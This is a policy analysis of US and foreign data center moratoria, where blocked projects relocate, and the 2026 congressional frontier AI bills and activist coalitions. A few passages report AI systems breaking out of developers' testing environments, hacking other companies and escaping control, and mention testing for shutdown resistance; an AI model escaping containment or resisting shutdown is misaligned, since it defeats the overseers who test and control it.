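The economist Noah Smith, who writes the blog Noahpinion, changed his assessment for this reason. His post *Banning data centers would blow up the U.S. economy* describes a familiar pattern in which states like New York keep new industries out and states like Texas take them. Smith thought that bans in a few Democratic states made no difference to AI, but that bans in nearly every state could seriously damage the economy. *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting* (Korolov, 2026) notes that by August many jurisdictions outside the United States had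 moratoria too.

However, a destination can reopen quickly. By 18 November, Texas regulators had resumed reviewing environmental permits, about two months after Abbott told them to stop, according to AP's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026). Texas could close again after Gina Hinojosa takes office in January. A company that needs years to plan and build has to guess which states will still be open when it applies.

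### Telling displacement from growth

Data centers are multiplying almost everywhere, so a building boom next to a place with a moratorium is weak evidence of displacement. The best evidence is the history of a single project in which a company is refused and then applies nearby with the same customer and a similar capacity. Even that can mislead if the company was already preparing the second site before the refusal.

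Without such a record, a researcher has to estimate how much capacity would have been planned anyway. Suppose a county's moratorium blocks 500 megawatts, and over the next year a neighboring county's planned capacity rises from 200 to 600 megawatts. If planned capacity doubled in similar counties far from any moratorium, the neighbor would have reached 400 megawatts without the moratorium. Only the other 200 can be displacement, which makes the rebuilt share 40%. Counting the neighbor's whole increase would give 80%. The evidence for displacement is stronger if the neighbor's unusual growth starts after the moratorium begins and fades after it ends.

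### Singapore and Johor

The clearest foreign example of displacement is in Southeast Asia. In 2019 Singapore's national government stopped approving new data centers. Data centers used about 7% of the country's electricity by 2020. The halt owed little to protest, so it is evidence of how companies respond to restrictions, but not of what protest movements do.

The government lifted the halt in January 2022 and invited applications under strict efficiency rules. In 2023 it chose four applicants to share about 80 megawatts, less than a tenth of the capacity of one large AI campus.

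Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait from Singapore, had only about 10 megawatts of data centers in 2021. By 2024 it had more than a gigawatt, counting projects under construction or in planning. Johor was an obvious alternative for companies that couldn't expand in Singapore, because it has cheaper land and power and is close enough to serve Singapore's customers with almost no added delay. Equinix and GDS, two of the companies that won a share of Singapore's 80 megawatts, also built in Johor.

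But Johor's boom continued after Singapore's halt ended, and much of it came from new demand. Chinese technology companies wanted advanced American chips that they could not legally buy for use at home, and Malaysian data centers could rent them those chips. The AI boom that began in late 2022 would have brought some of this business to Johor anyway. Singapore's halt probably explains why the data center boom started in Johor better than it explains how large that boom became.

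Johor has since become more selective too. By late 2024, a state committee had rejected nearly 30% of the applications it received, amid concern about water and electricity. Places that receive displaced projects can develop the same objections within a few years.

### Dublin and Amsterdam

In Ireland the main obstacle was the grid. From about 2021 regulators and the grid operator, EirGrid, effectively closed the Dublin area to new data center connections until around 2028. Data centers' share of the country's metered electricity still rose from 14% in 2021 to 22% in 2024, but this is not evidence that the halt failed, because the rise came mainly from companies with existing connections using more of their allowance. In December 2025 the regulator replaced the halt with conditions, including a requirement that large new sites provide their own generation or storage.

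Amsterdam and the neighboring municipality of Haarlemmermeer paused new data centers in July 2019. A year later they allowed limited growth in designated areas. The larger Dutch fight was over Zeewolde, a farming town where Meta planned what would have been the country's biggest data center. The party that opposed it won the local election in March 2022. Meta suspended the plan that month and dropped it that summer. The national government restricted the largest data centers to a few locations in the north.

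Also in March 2022, Meta announced a large data center in Talavera de la Reina, Spain. Choosing land, negotiating with officials and arranging power takes more than a few weeks, so Meta must have been working on the Spanish site while it still expected to build the Dutch one, and it may have planned to build both. The timing therefore doesn't show that the Spanish site replaced the Dutch one. Even if Meta did move the project, its duties under the EU AI Act would be the same, because Spain is also in the European Union.

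### The Gulf projects

Critics of moratoria often warn that blocked projects will move abroad. ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank that favors technology investment, said a day after New York's order that Americans should want AI to run on data centers in the United States "rather than pushing that investment overseas." The Gulf is the most likely destination for a large-scale move. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a planned five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, with one gigawatt for a project involving OpenAI. Saudi Arabia has comparable ambitions through Humain, a state-owned AI company.

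American local resistance did not cause these plans. The announcements came in the spring of 2025, before the wave of local restrictions. The Gulf states had money, cheap energy and a strong interest in AI, and the Trump administration wanted the deals.

Refusals at home could still persuade companies to use more of the space the Gulf offers. But the Gulf has become riskier since the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026. In April, *Big Tech's Data Center Assumptions Are Unraveling* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) cited the Emirates and Maine, whose House had just voted for a moratorium, as places that had upset companies' expectations about where they could safely build.

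### Safety rules that follow the company

A town that refuses a data center is still exposed to the model's risks, because a model trained in Abu Dhabi can help someone attack a hospital in Ohio. Toxic waste is different, because exporting it moves the hazard away from the town. The effect on safety therefore depends on whether the developer still has to follow the same rules after the move.

| Rule or power | If the site moves to another American state | If the site moves abroad |
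|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Mostly unchanged | Mostly unchanged for developers that serve those states |
| EU AI Act | Unchanged for models on the EU market | Unchanged for models on the EU market |
| Local rules on air, water and power costs | The new state's rules apply | The host country's rules apply |
| Physical inspection | The first state loses access; federal agencies keep theirs | Inspectors need the host government's consent |
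| Export licenses for advanced chips | Not required | Required for many countries, sometimes with conditions |
| Verification of a treaty | Unchanged | Depends on whether the host joins |

The laws in the first two rows apply to developers wherever their servers are, so almost every move seen so far has not weakened these laws. California can fine a company that has offices, customers and bank accounts in the state, even if the violation involved servers in another country. These laws rely mainly on documents, which a company can produce from anywhere.

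The protection is weaker when someone else uses the displaced capacity. Data center operators abroad rent to whoever pays, including developers that sell nothing in California or Europe. In 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases of hard drives holding training data, then used rented servers with Nvidia chips to build AI models. If blocking data centers in the United States made more capacity available in such places, some of it would go to companies not covered by American safety laws. Those companies would then use a larger share of the world's compute, even though American developers would be no less regulated.

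Advocates of fast construction make a related argument about China. R Street Institute's *New York Data Center Moratorium is Bad for the State and America* presents the pause as a setback in a contest for technological supremacy. The worry is reasonable in principle, since a delay that affects only American developers helps those who answer to other governments, but a delay of 12 or even 40 days makes little difference. The argument would be much stronger against a long halt in most of the country.

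### What depends on the building itself

SB 53 requires developers to explain how they protect model weights at foreign sites as well as American ones, but the threats depend on the location. A foreign government could pressure local staff, search the building or seize equipment, and an American court could do little about it. American sites also face dishonest employees and foreign spies, but the US government has a reason to protect the weights and the power to prosecute thieves.

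But chip export rules give Washington more control over some foreign data centers than over domestic ones. A company that fills a building in Ohio with advanced chips needs no export license. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed Humain and the Emirati AI company G42 to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. Officials can refuse the next shipment if a buyer breaks the terms.

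However, these license conditions depend on the officials who set them, so they are easier to discard than a state law that binds a developer. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a broader rule that combined limits on chip exports with security standards for data centers. The Trump administration abandoned it that May, before companies had to comply. Washington also loses leverage once the chips have arrived, because it cannot easily recover them and can only withhold future ones.

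A treaty limiting the training of frontier models would depend most on location, because governments would have to know where large numbers of chips are and be able to check how they are being used. No such treaty exists, but moving data centers to more countries could make one harder to reach. Each new host country would have to join, admit inspectors and accept limits on an industry it had just paid to attract.

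David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the advocacy group Evitable and supports an AI pause, argues in *The midterms weren’t really about data centers* (2026) that people who want to stop AI need to target the chips. The chip market is more concentrated than the land market. A zoning board controls one of thousands of possible sites. Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of AI compute, and chips designed by Google and Amazon provide much of the rest, according to Epoch AI. Sales records from a handful of companies could show where most compute goes, whichever counties block data centers.

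### Are a few large sites easier to watch?

Letting companies build large data centers at home could also help safety, because a gigawatt campus is hard to hide. It needs power lines or its own power plant, gives off heat that satellites can detect, and leaves permit records. Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A US regulator who wanted to know what most of the chips were doing could start with those companies' largest sites, and would not need a foreign government's permission to inspect the American ones.

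Local rules could break up that arrangement without reducing compute. New York's pause applies to data centers of 50 megawatts or more, and Birmingham's to those of 20 megawatts or more. These thresholds give developers a reason to build several smaller sites. A 100-day training run at the 10^26-operation threshold needs only about 40 megawatts, so a site small enough to avoid New York's pause could still train a model covered by the state's safety law. Today's leading models need far more compute than that. A developer could train one across several linked sites, though moving data between them would slow the training.

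Resistance can also have the opposite effect and push the largest projects onto remote land with few neighbors. The Department of Energy has invited companies to build on its sites, which already have guards and federal oversight. A remote campus is easy to see from above, but if it generates all its own electricity, no utility will have a record of its use.

Being able to monitor a site matters only if someone has the authority and expertise to do it. California's and New York's laws do not depend on officials entering data centers to check training runs, so a regulator would gain little today from having the servers nearby. The benefit would come if a future law required inspections or limited the size of training runs. Masley is unsure whether keeping data centers in one country would be good or bad, and points out that the concentration that makes AI easier to govern could also give whoever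 governs it too much power.

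## Has the data center fight helped or hindered AI safety laws so far?

Inspecting training runs inside data centers would require a new law. Members of Congress proposed several AI safety bills in 2026. Most would regulate frontier developers without restricting data center construction, but one would stop construction until Congress regulates AI.

### The Sanders–Ocasio-Cortez moratorium

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, announced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act on 25 March 2026. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), Sanders's office presented the bill as a "reasonable pause to the development of AI," although it would directly pause data center construction rather than AI development.

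The U.S. Senate's text of the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would bar companies from building new AI data centers or upgrading existing ones. A site would count as an AI data center if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and has the equipment that AI chips need, either liquid cooling or at least 20 kilowatts of power for a single rack of servers. A smaller site would also count if a company used it to develop or run AI models "at scale," which the bill doesn't define. That clause would cover sites that New York's pause leaves out because they are below 50 megawatts.

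The halt would last until Congress passed laws that met a list of conditions and expressly ended it. The laws would have to require federal approval of AI products before their release, prevent AI from displacing workers, and give the public a share of AI companies' wealth. Data centers built after the halt could not raise consumers' electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies. They would also have to create union jobs, and nearby communities could reject them.

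Pre-release approval is the bill's main safety provision. The government would have to make sure that AI products are safe and effective and do not threaten privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity." That is stricter than SB 53, which does not require developers to get permission. But the bill only makes approval a condition for ending the halt and does not create an approval process. Until Congress created one, developers could keep training and releasing models on the chips they already have. The condition also applies only to released products, while SB 53 covers models used internally as well.

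The moratorium's design resembles the "hammers" in the 1984 hazardous waste law, which threatened companies with an automatic ban if the EPA missed its deadlines. The moratorium would give AI companies a similar reason to want legislation. But the EPA only had to write technical standards, whereas Congress would have to agree on jobs, wealth, climate and AI safety to meet the moratorium's conditions for ending it. Congress could also repeal the moratorium without meeting any of those conditions, because one Congress cannot bind a later one.

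The bill also addresses the possibility that data centers would move abroad. From the day it became law, the Commerce Department would have to block exports of chips, computers, networking equipment and storage for AI use to any country without comparable laws. No country's laws meet all the conditions, so the ban would at first stop American companies from exporting new AI hardware to any country, including close allies.

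Under the bill, the Energy Secretary could subpoena companies and inspect sites, and would publish a quarterly report on each AI data center's water use, power use, noise, wages and financing. The bill sets no fines.

The bill's findings draw heavily on arguments for slowing AI. They open with ten statements and facts about business leaders and scientists. Nine concern AI itself, including AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that it wipes out humanity, and the other concerns the data center Meta is building in Louisiana. The findings also quote the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems.

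On the day the bill was announced, AP reported that it was unlikely to advance in either chamber (*Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, AP via PBS, 2026). Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version on 24 June with nine cosponsors, all Democrats (*Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, 2026). Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the committee with main responsibility for the bill, was not among them. At the end of August, LegiScan showed no action on either version beyond referral to committee (*Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). Both versions expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

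### The December 2025 order and its exception

While Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez wanted Congress to regulate AI, the White House was trying to stop states from doing so. President Trump set out the plan in *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, an executive order dated 11 December 2025. Because a president cannot cancel a state law by order, it directed the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify laws it considered too burdensome. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. The order also directed White House advisers to draft a federal law that would preempt state AI laws in conflict with the administration's policy.

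The order excluded some subjects from that proposed preemption, including child safety, a state's own use of AI, and data center infrastructure other than the permitting reforms that worry the AI Now Institute. Under such a law, a county could therefore keep its moratorium while California lost SB 53.

This exception may have weakened the opposition to preemption. If the administration had threatened zoning too, every county with a data center restriction would have had a reason to help defeat the proposal, and SB 53 would have benefited. The administration probably did not design the exception with that in mind, since it signed the order before most local restrictions existed and land use has long been a state and local matter.

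### The first federal bills would have overridden the states

In early June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Besides sections on AI literacy and the workforce, it had rules for frontier developers on transparency, incident reports and whistleblowers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. It also provided for independent verification organizations to check developers' safety work. The draft defined large frontier developers as those with more than $500 million in revenue.

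In return, the draft would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). States could still regulate how people use AI. Trahan's office said the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized." Safety groups and some conservatives objected. Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter," according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

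On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier rules as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, with two more sponsors from each party. The bill imposes greater duties on larger developers (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026).

| Developer | Test | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or started training, a model above 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
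| Large frontier | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending in the past 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an independent auditor every year; report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use |
| Very large frontier | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending in the past 36 months | Keep a federally licensed verification organization to assess its safety work continuously |

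The spending test would cover a company that raises billions from investors but sells little. Such a company can avoid SB 53's main duties because those depend on yearly revenue. A company with no revenue would still avoid the FRONTIER Act's heavier duties.

The verification organizations would judge whether a developer's precautions are adequate. In the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. An outside standard improves on California's approach, which lets developers choose their own thresholds, but this kind of standard could permit serious danger. A model expected to add $50 billion to the economy might pass even with a 10% chance of causing a $1 billion disaster, because the expected loss would be only $100 million.

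The Secretary of Commerce could also order a developer to stop developing, deploying or internally using a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewal only on a new finding. Breaking an order could cost $10 million per violation per day. SB 53 has no such emergency power, and its maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

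The July bill replaced the draft's three-year preemption with a permanent but narrower one, which barred states from imposing new obligations on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, audits or incident reports. Trahan's office named the California, New York and Illinois laws as the kind the clause targeted. The bill let states keep their generally applicable laws, so it would probably have left data center zoning alone.

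*Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay published soon after the bill's introduction, criticizes the ceiling because it would still bar states from stepping in if federal officials neglected or weakened the federal duties. The 1996 law on cell towers left towns in the same position.

### Two floors on the same day

On 19 November 2026, sixteen days after the midterm elections, Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act. The same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. Jacobs's office called the act "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Maloy welcomed the room it left Utah to write its own safeguards.

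By early December the SAFE AI Act was a discussion draft, and Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, had introduced the MONITOR Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the newsletter Transformer, compares these two with a third proposal. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and allow the government to block dangerous models, and none would preempt stronger state laws.

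| Proposal | Sponsors named so far | Main federal check on models | Stronger state rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft, June | One Republican, one Democrat | Transparency, incident reports, independent verification | Barred for three years if they regulate model development |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Three Republicans, three Democrats | Audits, verification and emergency orders | Barred permanently on transparency, audits and incident reports |
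| FRONTIER Act, revised, November | One Democrat (Trahan) | Independent verification and power to block dangerous models | Allowed |
| SAFE AI Act, November–December | Two Democrats, one Republican | Government testing against federal standards before release or internal use | Allowed |
| MONITOR Act, December | One Democrat (Schiff) | Federal approval before release | Allowed |

Hashim, Irwin and Ford consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models directly, while the other two bills rely on independent organizations. Federal officials could also require a company to set and follow limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, and to maintain human oversight of AI research. Developers would be liable for some of the harm their models do to third parties.

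Their main criticism is the delay. The power to issue emergency halts would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would not apply for 18 months. Frontier models could change a lot in that time.

The closest thing to a shared demand is pre-release approval, which appears in both Schiff's MONITOR Act and the Sanders bill. But Schiff's bill would apply to advanced models whether or not anyone builds another data center. Hashim, Irwin and Ford see it as a way to write the Trump administration's existing approach into law, so the idea of federal approval did not depend on the moratorium campaign.

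### What the midterms changed

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November and will decide which bills get hearings and votes once they take control in January 2027. They cannot pass frontier AI rules alone, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and President Trump can veto them. Sponsors will also have to reintroduce every pending bill.

*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026), published on the legal site Lawfare, reports that AI was rarely the main issue in the campaign. The best-documented promises about AI concerned data centers and came from candidates for governor. Hinojosa's conditions for ending a moratorium in Texas did not include model safety. Voters rejected the data center industry's position on nearly every local ballot measure on election day, but those measures did not address what Congress should do about AI models.

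Smith connects the election to a $2.5 trillion fall in technology shares over the following days, suggesting that investors expected the new Congress to be tougher on the industry. MacCarthy and Klaus instead blame a November crash on doubts about AI revenue. The two explanations can't be distinguished using share prices, and both could be right.

Industry money funded more than one side of the campaign. Leading the Future, a network of political committees, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It sought a single national framework instead of separate state laws. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards and is unrelated to the polling company Public First.

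It is hard to tell how many races this spending decided, since political committees often support candidates who would have won anyway. But Leading the Future did not get federal preemption, and the three strongest frontier proposals before Congress at the start of December all leave stricter state laws in place. A bill with preemption might still pass in the next Congress. *The strongest AI bills yet* also reports that the companies' political spending in 2028 will likely be far larger than in the midterms.

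### Did data centers put AI safety on the agenda?

None of the eleven members of Congress who sponsored the data center moratorium at its introduction, including Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez, is among the ten who have sponsored the frontier AI bills since July. Shared sponsors would be the most visible sign that resistance to data centers had strengthened the safety bills.

The lack of overlap is weak evidence because both lists are short. Ten House Democrats sponsored the moratorium and five have sponsored a frontier bill. If they had chosen independently from about 213 House Democrats, there would be roughly an 80% chance of no overlap. The lists therefore don't show an alliance between the two causes or any sign that supporters of one avoid the other.

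The sponsors' stated reasons are more informative, and none of the statements cited here mentions data centers. In July, one sponsor of the FRONTIER Act pointed to an advanced system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week, according to a release from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Jacobs said companies' models were breaking out of test environments and hacking other companies. Beyer cited recent AI incidents and expert warnings. In September, Schiff (2026) cited expert warnings and developers' loss of control over AI agents as reasons to act in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*.

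Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and sponsor of the July bill, is a useful case because his district includes Loudoun County, the data center hub, so local anger about construction should have reached his office early. In August he wanted to add rules on containing models to the FRONTIER Act. Kelley (2026) reports in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face prompted this. Lawmakers may have reasons they don't state, though. One whose constituents were angry about a data center might still talk about an escaped model, because it is a better argument for model rules than a noisy building.

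The dates also count against the agenda hypothesis. The Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ban on state AI rules from a budget bill in July 2025. California signed SB 53 that September, and New York signed the RAISE Act in December. Local governments adopted most of their data center restrictions later, in 2026. Public demand for AI rules also stayed level in Annenberg's surveys while opposition to data centers grew.

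The best remaining evidence for the hypothesis is the change from a ceiling in July to a floor in November. By then, hundreds of counties had restricted data centers and voters had just backed more restrictions, often in Republican areas. Members of Congress might well have concluded from this that overriding state and local decisions about AI was unpopular. Maloy's emphasis on Utah's freedom to act is consistent with this.

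But the shift has other likely causes. Trahan seems to have accepted preemption in June and July to win Obernolte's support. Once Democrats had won the House, she had less need to make that concession, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of her revised bill, though Trahan has said they are still talking. Some Republicans had opposed preemption since at least June, when Roy called it a non-starter. The summer's incidents also made it harder to argue that states should do less. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors had probably started their outline well before the vote, since few congressional offices could agree on a bill of that scope in sixteen days.

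The influence of concerns about AI on the data center fight is easier to document than the reverse. Sanders' bill quotes Hinton, the 2023 pause letter and a call to prohibit superintelligence as reasons to stop data center construction. No sponsor of a frontier AI bill has publicly credited the data center fight for it.

The moratorium could also have helped less directly. A demand to stop all construction might make audits and incident reports look moderate, and companies might accept them to avoid something worse. Sociologists call this a radical flank effect. It requires a credible threat, and a bill with eleven sponsors and no movement in committee probably wasn't one. Hundreds of local restrictions are a more credible threat to the companies, but a federal audit rule would not lift any of them.

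### Did moratoria take the place of safety laws?

Masley argues the opposite, that a moratorium lets politicians look tough on AI without regulating the models, and that it uses up some of the limited attention voters and lawmakers give to AI. If Masley is right, the places that fought data centers hardest should have done less about model safety than they otherwise would have.

Congress's record offers some support for the view that the data center fight has hindered AI safety laws. By early December, Congress had passed only one major bill that responds to the fight, BAAJA. It addresses electricity costs and permits but not frontier models. Voters whose main complaint was their power bill may now feel that Congress has acted. The frontier bills are still drafts or waiting in committee.

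But there is little reason to think BAAJA displaced a safety law. Lawmakers had wanted to change permitting for years, mostly to build power lines and pipelines faster, and the bill covers far more than data centers. The moratorium bill can hardly have displaced anything either, since little happened to it after its introduction. It and the FRONTIER Act both went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and could have competed for time there, but in August Subramanyam was still pushing for a September committee vote on the FRONTIER Act. The frontier proposals also became stronger in the same months that local restrictions multiplied.

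Other subjects seem to be taking up more of the attention Congress gives to AI. In the first week of December, both chambers held hearings on the alleged diversion of Nvidia chips to China, and *The strongest AI bills yet* expects many more such hearings after January. The new committee chairs will have to choose between holding those hearings and working on frontier bills, whatever happens to local data centers.

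### What the states did

States are a better comparison because some have acted on both data centers and frontier AI safety. California, New York and Illinois are the three states with frontier safety laws, according to AEI.

| State | Frontier safety law | Statewide halt on data centers |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Signed December 2025, amended March 2026 | Pause on environmental permits for large sites since July 2026 |
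| California | Signed September 2025 | None |
| Illinois | Enacted July 2026 | None, though the governor announced a pause in tax breaks |
| Texas | None | Permits halted in September 2026 and resumed by mid-November |
| Maine | None | Passed by the legislature in 2026, vetoed by the governor |

New York fits neither hypothesis. Hochul signed the safety law months before pausing permits, so the pause could not have produced the law. The pause did not replace the law either, because the state kept preparing to enforce it and the Attorney General announced a dedicated unit in November, four months into the pause.

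Illinois also acted on both data centers and AI models in 2026, through separate measures. California has done the most to regulate models but has no statewide halt on data centers. Illinois, California and New York all have Democratic legislatures, and California and New York have large technology industries, which may explain their interest in AI rules even without the data center dispute.

Texas, Maine and Ohio fit Masley's pattern better. None of them has a frontier law, but the governments of Texas and Maine acted or tried to act on data centers, and Ohio held about half of November's ballot measures. This would count as substitution only if these states would have regulated frontier models without a data center fight, and nothing suggests that Texas or Ohio was close to doing so.

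Five or six states are too few to answer the question, and frontier AI bills in Congress have too few sponsors to compare. Recorded votes would be a better test. If the House votes on a frontier bill in 2027, a researcher could check whether members whose districts had a data center dispute were more likely to support it than members of the same party from similar districts without one.

Texas may provide an earlier answer. If lawmakers there add rules for AI developers to the laws Hinojosa wants passed before a moratorium ends, the data center fight will have helped produce a law on AI model safety in a state that had none.

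## Can pause advocates and anti-AI groups act together?

Texas lawmakers will add rules for AI developers to a data center law only if someone asks for them. The largest national campaign against data centers is instead asking Congress to halt the approval and construction of very large ones. More than 520 organizations signed the June 2026 request, according to Food & Water Watch's *500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026). In the passage that the organizers quoted, the signers object to energy demand, pollution, strained water supplies, higher electricity prices, lost jobs, social instability and economic concentration, but don't mention AI systems that escape human control or help someone build a weapon.

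Pause advocates have few people to press their demand about AI models. PauseAI, a volunteer network with groups in more than 15 countries, drew 300 people to a London protest that it considers the largest AI safety protest up to mid-2026. In Utah, about 1,100 people came to one county's vote on a data center, according to Waging Nonviolence's *The data center backlash that’s uniting America*. This difference in turnout helps explain why some pause advocates want an alliance with data center opponents. Whether it could work depends on what each group would accept as a victory.

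### Six groups and their demands

Food & Water Watch, an American environmental group, began calling for a national data center moratorium in 2025, with support from over 230 organizations. After that number had more than doubled, the group launched the Stop Data Centers Coalition. Food & Water Watch's *The New Coalition Taking on Big Tech’s AI Data Centers* (2026) lists a coordinating committee of eight groups, including Our Revolution, which grew out of Bernie Sanders' 2016 presidential campaign, and environmental and health groups from North Carolina and Pennsylvania. The coalition supports the Sanders–Ocasio-Cortez moratorium bill.

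The AI Now Institute also wants a national halt, but only until Congress passes protections for the public. It is more concerned than the coalition with what data centers are used for. Its *North Star Data Center Policy Toolkit* includes measures meant to keep them from serving technology that harms the public.

Other groups start from concern about catastrophic risk. In March, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a set of 33 principles it had organized. The signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. They also want off-switches, testing of chatbots for harm to mental health, and criminal penalties for some executives. The declaration does not mention data centers, electricity or water.

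ControlAI wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence and has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and staff on the risk of extinction, but its leaders oppose banning new American data centers. Leahy and Alfour argue in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* that such a ban does not directly address the danger and that companies could still build dangerous AI. PauseAI wants a binding international treaty that pauses the development of the most advanced general-purpose AI.

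The conservative group Humans First organizes protests against data centers and campaigns for what it calls an "America First AI policy," according to Axios' *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers* (2026).

| Group | Main demand | Main worry | Position on data centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop Data Centers Coalition | National halt to construction | Power bills, water, pollution, corporate power | Against all new large ones |
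| AI Now Institute | Halt until protections exist | Local harm, corporate power | Against, until then |
| Humans First | Federal approval of the most powerful models | Power of technology companies, harm to families | Against "unchecked" expansion |
| Future of Life Institute | Ban on superintelligence until it is safe | Loss of human control, concentrated power | None in its declaration |
| ControlAI | Worldwide ban on superintelligence | Extinction | Against a construction ban |
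| PauseAI | Treaty pausing advanced AI | Catastrophe | Campaigns on models, not buildings |

### Where the demands conflict

Suppose a data center in an empty desert ran on its own solar panels and batteries, used no fresh water, and trained a superintelligence. Most of the complaints in the letter to Congress would not apply to it, but it is exactly what ControlAI wants to prevent. Those complaints would apply to a noisy data center that streams films next to a housing estate, which ControlAI has no reason to oppose. Most real projects fall somewhere in between, so members of both camps can attend the same protest, though a developer's offer to fix the noise could divide them.

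The groups also disagree about whether AI could end humanity. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* doubts that they can form an effective coalition, because some fear that outcome while others dismiss the fear as industry hype. The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders are closer to the second view. In *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026), they argue that OpenAI and Anthropic both profit from the belief that their products are dangerously powerful, and that the political fight over "safety" is mostly marketing. They want organizers to reject that framing and campaign against concentrated wealth.

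Someone who thinks AI is overrated can still want to stop companies from taking extreme risks with it. The writer Astra Taylor, interviewed in The New Republic's *Transcript*, doubts that AI is as good as companies claim. But she believes executives who say AI might annihilate humanity, even as they build it, and she calls that level of risk "demented." Someone with both views would probably care more about corporate power than about testing models, but could support rules on both.

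Ownership is harder to agree on. Schneier and Sanders want AI under public control, and the Sanders–Ocasio-Cortez bill would give the public a share of AI companies' wealth. For a pause advocate, a publicly owned superintelligence is no safer than one owned by a company, and citizens who receive a share of the profits have a reason to want the industry to grow. Taylor raises a similar concern about a public stake, but she worries that Americans would depend on an industry that displaces workers and burns fossil fuels.

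### Where the demands meet

The groups agree most clearly in opposing federal preemption of state AI rules. When Congress considered a ten-year ban on such rules in 2025, the opponents included Senators Sanders and Ed Markey on the left and Steve Bannon and Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene on the right, as well as union leaders and religious conservatives. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes how two Republican senators negotiated a five-year version with exemptions. It collapsed after Bannon and others complained to one of the senators, Marsha Blackburn, who then helped remove the ban. The AI Now Institute's proposed wording for a federal moratorium would likewise let states and towns set stricter rules.

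That alliance succeeded because its members didn't have to agree on what the state rules should be. Some wanted to protect children from chatbots, and others objected to any federal intrusion. Writing a law is harder, and in *Press Play To Continue*, an essay published soon after the moratorium bill was announced, Leicht expects a coalition that could block preemption to fall apart over the details of any bill it tried to pass.

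Several of the groups share at least one positive demand, that an outside body review or approve powerful AI systems. In May 2026, more than 60 people loyal to President Trump, including Bannon, signed a Humans First letter asking him to examine and approve the most powerful models before release, according to Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026). The Sanders–Ocasio-Cortez bill would also require federal approval, and the Future of Life Institute's declaration calls for independent review of highly autonomous systems that people might not be able to control, before development begins.

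They might still disagree about the test. Humans First's chair, Amy Kremer, says stories about chatbots manipulating children and helping people commit crimes drew her to the issue. A regulator focused on those harms could approve a model without testing whether it would resist shutdown. But an agency with the power to refuse a release would be useful to all of these groups, and they could argue about its standards later.

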